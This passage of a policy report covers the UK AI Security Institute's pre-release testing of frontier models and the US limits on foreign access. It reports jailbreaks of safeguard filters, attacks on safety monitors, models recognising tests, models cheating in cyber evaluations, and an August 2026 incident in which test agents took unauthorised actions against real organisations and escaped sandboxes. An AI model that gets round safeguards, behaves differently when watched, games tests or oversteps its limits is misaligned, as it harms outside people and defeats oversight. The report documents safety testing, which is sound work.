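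For a thorough test, AISI wants both the version of the model that the public will get and a helpful-only version that has not been trained to refuse requests. It also wants to control the filters and be able to fine-tune the model. Before and during the test, its staff want to talk to the company's engineers and see the company's own results. Only named staff may work on a given test, and they use code names for the company and the exercise. AISI wants companies to keep no logs of its questions, as officials wanted in 2023.

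Testers then try to find the most the model can do. They reword prompts, add software tools and look for ways around its safeguards. They practise on one set of tasks and measure on another, because a score on the practice tasks would be too high. The tests range from written questions, which another AI model marks against experts' criteria, to simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. In the most expensive studies, AISI compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

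How far AISI goes depends on what it finds:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If these tests show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on tailored prompts, new attacks and some work by outside experts.
- A large jump in ability calls for full expert testing and perhaps a study with human participants, which can take several weeks.

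AISI shares its findings with the company before a model launches. In 2024 it was still working out how much to reveal, since a company needs enough detail to fix a problem but could also use that detail to prepare its next model for the same test. It had also not decided how to tell a company about a finding that touched on national security.

AISI described these stages as its "ideal end state", so an actual test could be much shorter. One solution under consideration was to do most testing on a similar model that the company could supply earlier. Testers would then have to show that the two models were similar enough for the results to apply to both.

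### The models tested before release

The public record from 2024 to August 2026 includes these tests. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts cited here.

| Model | Company | Time allowed | Kind of access | What appeared in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | – | – | A report in TIME, from three people with knowledge of the test |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Anthropic | – | Joint test with the American institute | Technical report, 19 November 2024 |
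| o1 | OpenAI | – | Joint test with the American institute | Results on AISI's blog, 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic | – | Models with and without protection, early versions of filters, filter scores, internal documents | Anthropic's summary, September 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI | Repeated rounds from May 2025 to the launches in July and August | Helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, written reasoning of the safety monitors | OpenAI's summary, September 2025 |
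| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Less than a week | – | A finding in Anthropic's system card; AISI's post, November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | – | A version from before release | AISI's post, November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | – | – | AISI's post on its cyber abilities, April 2026, and results for a newer version in May |

AISI tested Mythos Preview before any general release, but not necessarily before the organisations in Project Glasswing had it.

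The list is probably incomplete. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though this figure includes tests after release and models with published weights. Google has confirmed that AISI tested Gemini 2.5 but has not said when. AISI also published cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but its summary does not make clear whether testing began before launch.

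Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model discussed here with a published limit on testing time, which Charnock and colleagues noted was less than a week. AISI had earlier allowed one to two weeks for even its quickest tests, including checking and reporting. Its tools may have become faster by 2025, but the limit still left little time to follow up a surprising result.

The table also shows a change in how AISI works. In 2024 the British and American institutes examined a nearly finished model and published a report on it. By 2025 AISI was working with companies for months, and the companies published most of what the public learned. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) argues that such continuing work can achieve more than a single test before launch.

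### What the tests changed

The best-documented results concern safeguards. AISI's testers searched for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past a model's protections for a wide range of harmful requests. In May 2025 they began with OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

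AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing how it enforced its usage rules. It also retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous content. In several cases, AISI found that harmful material could pass in or out without triggering a check, and OpenAI corrected the settings that allowed this.

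By the end of the tests, AISI considered the protections substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off its account-banning system for the tests; with it on, an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing a jailbreak.

Anthropic gave British and American testers several early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that they could get content past a filter by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed this flaw. A more serious universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in coded text, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

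These examples show that voluntary testing can make a product safer. It is harder to tell from them how much safer, because both companies chose what to describe. Anthropic does not separate AISI's findings from those of the American institute, and it writes that testers found some flaws only after release. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports it had dealt with before each launch. It also had other testers, who spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does endorse both accounts, and it confirms that the companies gave AISI non-public tools and details.

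AISI's wider results support the view that safeguards have improved, at least at some companies. For certain kinds of request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

A company can repair a filter much more easily than it can remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. If AISI found that a model could help a novice make a weapon, the company would have to rely on its safeguards, limit who could use the model or withhold it. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's summary describes a launch delayed or cancelled because of AISI's results.

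### What a clean result can miss

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's success at a dangerous task as a lower bound on its abilities, and says that success in one setting may not predict how the model performs in others. When the model does nothing dangerous, the value of the result depends partly on how many times the testers tried.

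Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it behaves well on a single attempt is 0.999, and the chance that it behaves well on all *n* attempts, so that testers miss the problem, is 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,600 | 1% |

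After 300 attempts without a problem, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves less than about once in 100 attempts. They need 3,000 clean attempts to lower that limit to about once in 1,000. Even at that rate, a million similar attempts by customers of a popular product would produce about 1,000 failures.

Time and query limits determine which row of the table testers can reach. If each attempt takes an hour and the company's limits allow 20 at once, 300 attempts take 15 hours and 3,000 take more than six days, not counting the time to check results. A team with less than a week could not finish the larger test and report on it properly.

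For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI normally ran each task 10 times per model. That is reasonable for estimating what a model can usually do, especially across many tasks, but it gives little information about rare behaviour in any one task. Even the rate of common behaviour remains uncertain. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview broke through one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

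If the company caps the total computing power for testing, AISI also has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. It has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so testers can miss an ability if they set a low limit on each attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent in the way the example assumes. A model may misbehave often in one situation and never in another, in which case 3,000 repeats of the wrong task would miss behavior that a single attempt at the right one might reveal.

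Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, reaching an answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. Unless staff read through what a model did, they may credit it with a skill it never used.

### What testers cannot see from outside

Some problems with black-box access remain even when testers make more attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this because AISI and Anthropic studied the same issue with different access to the model.

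Both wanted to know whether the model could recognise a test, because a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. The published source for this finding is a brief reference in Anthropic's own report on the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*.

Anthropic's researchers could also examine the model's internal states. They found that over the course of training, artificial test scenarios came to produce stronger signals linked to fake or fictional material. When the researchers suppressed some of these signals, in effect making the scenarios seem more real to the model, it misbehaved more often. It still did no worse overall than two earlier Claude models.

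The findings are compatible. Anthropic suggests that the model could probably recognise tests from early in this stage of training, and that later training made the recognition more prominent. A tester who can only ask questions can count how often a model writes that it is in a test, but cannot tell what influences its behaviour when it writes nothing on the subject.

AISI now has deeper access to companies' safeguards than it is publicly known to have to models' internals. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and in July 2026 AISI described how it attacks the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. This work helps AISI find gaps in a company's defences, but it does not let AISI repeat the kind of internal experiment that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5.

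### Who decides what to publish and when to release

The companies largely control what the public learns about pre-launch tests. AISI handles their secrets under rules for commercially sensitive information. The access agreements that officials negotiated from 2023 are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company can veto a publication or only ask for changes.

Even published test results can come too late to inform customers. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The American institute, then called US AISI, dated its technical report 19 November, when customers had already been using the model for four weeks (US AISI, 2024). Anthropic had the results earlier, in time for them to influence the launch, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

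AISI combines many of its other results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Officials can see from this how quickly the threat is growing. But AISI says it did not intend the report to compare particular models or companies, so a government deciding whether to let its hospitals use a specific product would learn little from it.

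The companies' control has limits. AISI named Mythos Preview when it published its results for that model, and in August 2026 it published an account that named Anthropic and OpenAI and embarrassed them as well as AISI itself. AISI can evidently publish unwelcome findings, at least once a model is in use.

AISI has no power to delay a release, whatever it finds. It can warn the company, advise British ministers or, if its agreements allow, tell the public, but the company decides whether to release the model. There was also no agreed test result that would require a company to wait. AISI wrote in 2024 that it hoped to define in advance which scores would show that a model had reached a dangerous level, but it was still developing the tests and thresholds.

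### The August 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the attempts it considered most serious had failed and that it had found no resulting real-world harm. It had not expected behaviour this severe.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol acts this way in one run out of 35, the behaviour would not appear in a set of 10 runs about three times in four.

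AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most that the models could do, so the agents did not break out of a sealed test environment. Such settings were common in the field, but they meant that AISI ran these models with fewer protections than any ordinary customer would encounter.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had allowed internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had not told the agents to stay within clear limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means, though agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody was monitoring the runs with tools designed to catch such behaviour as it happened.

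The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI missed it until security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. They contained the problem within about an hour. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people outside the institute being careful, with little margin for error.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after work supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had made three changes:

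- Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and technical controls restrict what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring during a test can flag or block actions outside the agreed limits.
- Staff design each test on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions, and they check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August under new conditions. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked testers working with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check the test environment before each evaluation, state the limits in every prompt and monitor each run live. It would discuss exceptions with the testers. OpenAI promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access,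 according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

These conditions are sensible and closely resemble the changes AISI was making itself. They also give a company more say over how a government examines its product. A tester who believes a realistic test needs internet access may now have to persuade the developer first.

The incident weakens an argument that supporters of outside testing often make, which is that a government tester is independent and has no launch date to meet. Independence does not make a tester good at containing a dangerous model. AISI had a less protected version of the model than the public did, so an error by the tester could cause harm that the finished product's safeguards would have prevented.

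It is a poor argument for leaving all testing to the companies, though. In July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from a private tester's faulty environment. It then reviewed its internal tests and found several badly configured environments, but none had led to a breach of outside systems. OpenAI also disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed environment during an evaluation. Developers and outside testers had made similar mistakes because their precautions had not kept up with the models.

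AISI's openness also counts in its favour. It found the problem itself, published an account within a week and described its own errors. It also said it planned an independent review by METR, which matters because an institute that examines others should not be the only judge of its own failure. The test revealed behaviour that companies and governments needed to know about, even if AISI's settings helped to cause it and the institute could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

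The case for giving outside testers deep access therefore now depends more on whether they can show that their test environments are secure. AISI's new safeguards are a reasonable start, but its published account is not yet independent proof that they work. Until AISI has such proof, a home government that wants to keep a model from foreign testers can cite an actual containment failure as well as the general risk of leaks.

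## The United States in 2026: testing at home and limits on foreign access

Six weeks before AISI's agents overstepped their limits, the American government cut off every foreign tester's access to a model in one evening by sending the developer a letter. That summer it also expanded its own access to new models, under a framework it has not published.

### Testing by agreement

Like AISI, CAISI depends on companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which both companies promised access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing test results, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

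Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also agreed in May 2026 to give American officials early access for national-security tests. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft lists the same five developers, but not Meta, as having submitted models to CAISI.

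### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump gave this testing a more formal structure in Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It was to work as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
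2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. American officials therefore see a model first and help decide who sees it next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". The stated purpose of the partners' access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not mention allied governments or their safety institutes, so AISI could become a trusted partner but has no right to be one.

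The order also moves decisions away from the officials whom foreign institutes know best. CAISI represents the United States in the international network of institutes, but the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge of the framework. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

The Congressional Research Service points out that developers may decline to take part, that the threshold may cover too few models, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers may target the sensitive model details that the government collects.

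### What is still secret

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Classifying the threshold makes sense because a hostile state could learn from it which abilities most worry American officials. It is harder to see why the rules on who gets access, and when, must also be secret.

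On 2 September, Allen explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. A week later, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raised all three questions in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. The third question already mattered in practice to Britain, because the White House had asked companies that autumn to withhold new models from it. An outside government that cannot read the framework cannot tell whether a company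 that refuses it access to a model is following a rule, doing Washington a favour or making its own choice.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are final.

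The accord brings in Meta and adds a check on how companies manage risk, whereas CAISI tests the models themselves. But a company has more control over an inspection when it hires the auditor than when a government does the testing. The reported terms don't give foreign governments a role in choosing the auditors or a right to read their findings.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for general use. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company by letter not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published its account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

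Lutnick cited national-security laws but did not specify the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the government about the jailbreak.

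An official gave a different explanation in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model now had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* gave a third account, linking the order to suspected use of the model from China.

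All three accounts may be true, but the remedy for each is different. A developer can fix a jailbreak and check its customers more carefully, but it cannot repair the government's computers. Without a stated reason, Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the department. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

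The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell on short notice which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for all customers. American agencies, including the Pentagon, reportedly continued to use Anthropic's most advanced models (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

Some early users of the older Mythos Preview also kept their access. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that American security firms still had the preview while a European agency did not, and that Anthropic seemed to be deciding case by case. If so, Anthropic cut off some foreign users because it judged this prudent, even though Lutnick had not clearly ordered it to.

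More than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to drop the controls, arguing that they made it harder to find and fix software flaws. Officials lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but he gave no details. Anthropic described the first users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that foreign governments did not know when they would get access.

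On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned from 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the decision on the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not concede that the original order had gone too far, so the department could use the same method again.

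### How an export rule reaches a tester abroad

Suppose an AISI employee in London sends Fable 5 a question. Anthropic's computers run the model and return an answer, and the weights never leave the company's control. It is not obvious that this is an export. The US government has to establish four things for the exchange to require an American licence.

First, the government needs a way to bind the company. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions and doesn't require a new public rule. Lutnick cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

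Second, export law has to cover the model. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say which item the two models were necessary for.

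Third, giving access has to count as an export. Exporting ordinarily means sending something out of the country, which would cover giving access to the employee in London. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule would apply if AISI sent the same employee to work at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it explains how the order could reach Anthropic's own foreign staff.

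Finally, the rule has to apply to this user. Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so British civil servants needed one too. Mayer Brown calls this requirement unprecedented. It let the department shut out AISI without finding anything wrong with the institute.

If the government is right on all four points, Anthropic breaks American law by answering the question. The government could then punish the company even if the tester has broken no law and is beyond the reach of American courts.

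The third point is the most doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate such use. This suggests that the bureau does not yet have that power.

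*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reaches a similar conclusion from the bureau's definition of "release". The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it, because the technology stays hidden. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

The government would probably reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious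 copying does not make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another possible legal basis, which the essay also examines. A particular answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user would certainly have received that answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, before anyone knew what they would answer. Rozenshtein still thought the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter.

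The objections seem stronger for now, at least where a tester only asks questions, but they are much weaker for deeper access. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. American export law can therefore most easily prevent white-box testing, which gives evaluators the most reliable results.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic announced its compliance the same night, since a company that ignored the order and lost in court could face criminal penalties. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. A week later the department withdrew the controls.

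### Whether AISI kept its access

AISI had finished its most important work before the order. Anthropic lists AISI among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models and was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access before release.

AISI almost certainly lost both models when the order took effect, because the order covered it as a foreign public body. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street spent the following weekend asking for a British exemption, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide and mentioned no exception for AISI. According to Anthropic, the first organisations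 to get Mythos 5 back were American.

No published statement says that AISI lost access. A secret exemption is possible, but it would contradict the reported American answer. AISI had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when the model began taking unauthorised actions in AISI's cyber test.

The debate also showed how differently the British and American governments treated Anthropic. Four days earlier, the American government had stopped the company's model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. In the debate, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the same model's safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that finding. Anthropic had said that no tester found a universal jailbreak, which does not rule out narrower ones. The peer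 asked for a legal power to delay dangerous launches, and the minister offered continued support for AISI and existing regulators.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result with OpenAI without an export order. On 26 June the company said it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the models could do and was limiting the release at their request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this as pressure from the administration and says the government vetted the partners.

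OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and the best way to reach wider release within weeks, but said it did not want this kind of government control over early access to become the "long-term default". Its main rival had lost two products overnight two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

### The disagreement over licensing

Trump stated in the June order that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Taft therefore calls the framework a middle ground, in which companies choose whether to take part. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and courts would quickly block an attempt.

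Others think a licensing system exists anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. In October, Conner also described it as a de facto licensing system.

Just Security's argument is sound for the order but does not settle the question of the June letter. Lutnick did invoke existing statutes, and even a doubtful reading of them was enough to take a model off the market at once. A company can still decline the framework without breaking any law, but it now has to consider that the government may use export controls against a model that officials have not had time to examine. They did so in Anthropic's case after asking for a pause and not getting one.

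Judging by the events of June, "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to those two companies. It is less clear that the phrase fits the framework, because outsiders cannot check whether companies need approval at the end of the 30 days or only have to wait. A normal licensing system would also have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could also specify when a foreign safety institute may test a model and which American official it should ask.

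## September and October 2026: the White House asks companies to hold models back from Britain

The American government had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The institute had gone without one of the company's models before, but this time Washington used no known legal power. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. In October the White House reportedly dropped the request after a British minister lobbied against it.

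### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, which AISI tests the same week |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump meets the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the UN |
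| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed Politico's story |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, says AISI will keep its early access |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so it measures how long the public knew about the request. The accounts cited here do not give the dates on which the White House made and withdrew the request. The Telegraph's report appeared 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, which AISI would normally have started testing before release. During those 40 days, AISI did test another new model, Astra, in early September.

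### What AISI missed

Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences and did not put it on general sale. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes two access schemes, one for specialists who defend computer systems and one for life scientists. Anthropic said it had developed the scheme for life scientists in partnership with the American government. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the model had relaxed safeguards and went only to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

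These restrictions made the loss more serious for AISI. When a company sells a model publicly, AISI can at least test it afterwards as a customer, but nobody in Britain could buy Mythos 5.1. The relaxed safeguards would also have helped testers see what the underlying model could do.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. Jones calls this the first time Anthropic bypassed AISI. This can only be true of recent years, because Politico reported in 2024 that AISI had not tested Claude 3 before its release.

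AISI could not have run all its usual tests in September anyway, because it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident in which AI agents overstepped their limits. It did not announce until 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. It therefore lost less time on cyber tests than it would seem from the dates, though it could probably still have examined the model's safeguards and knowledge of biology.

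### Whether companies withheld other models

The claim that Anthropic withheld a second model comes from Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly reported that AISI would not get access to the three models launched on 22 September, and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Kelly relied on Politico's story, and neither company had replied to a request for confirmation. Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarises the same story but names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic withheld.

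The three models had been out for two days when Politico published, so AISI could presumably use them like any other customer. It would have missed early access and any version without the usual safeguards. If the White House made its request before 22 September, Anthropic may well have kept Opus 5.5 from AISI until launch, but nobody has confirmed this on the record.

OpenAI's actions are even less clear. AISI tested Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in the week of its release, although OpenAI classed the model's cyber capability as "critical". Either the White House asked OpenAI to hold new models back after that test, or it had already asked and made an exception for Astra. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and no public evidence shows whether it withheld Sol and Luna from AISI.

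### What each side said

Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first, "because they're American companies", and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received them. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

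Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Its only published explanation was in its Mythos 5.1 announcement, where it wrote that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to include more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Anthropic did not mention AISI or any request to leave out foreign testers. But it described foreign access as something to arrange with Washington, which suggests that it did not feel free to decide alone.

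Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. When the Financial Times story broke, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic, to make models safer. This was probably true, since AISI and Anthropic were both still studying the July incident, but the Cabinet Office did not say whether AISI had Mythos 5.1.

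Others in Britain were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026), a commentary published six days before Politico's story, presented AISI's access as a form of patronage that depended on the companies and, officials now suspected, on the American government. British officials therefore seem to have learned of or guessed the White House's role before the public did.

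The published evidence varies in strength from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first | Anthropic's own announcement |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | The Financial Times, and de Zoete on the record |
| The White House asked two companies to hold models back | An unnamed American official to Politico and an unnamed British official to Bloomberg |
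| The National Cyber Director's office made the request | Politico's unnamed sources |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's reporting that it "appears" to have agreed; Anthropic has not said so |
| Anthropic also withheld Opus 5.5 | Kelly's reading of Politico |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph, then Narayan on the record |

There is strong evidence for the request, although both officials were anonymous, because they worked for governments on opposite sides of the matter and the American defended the policy instead of denying it. The connection between the request and Mythos 5.1 is the least certain part. If the White House asked before 1 September, Anthropic probably left AISI out to comply. If it asked later, Anthropic had already left AISI out on its own judgement or after a less formal conversation.

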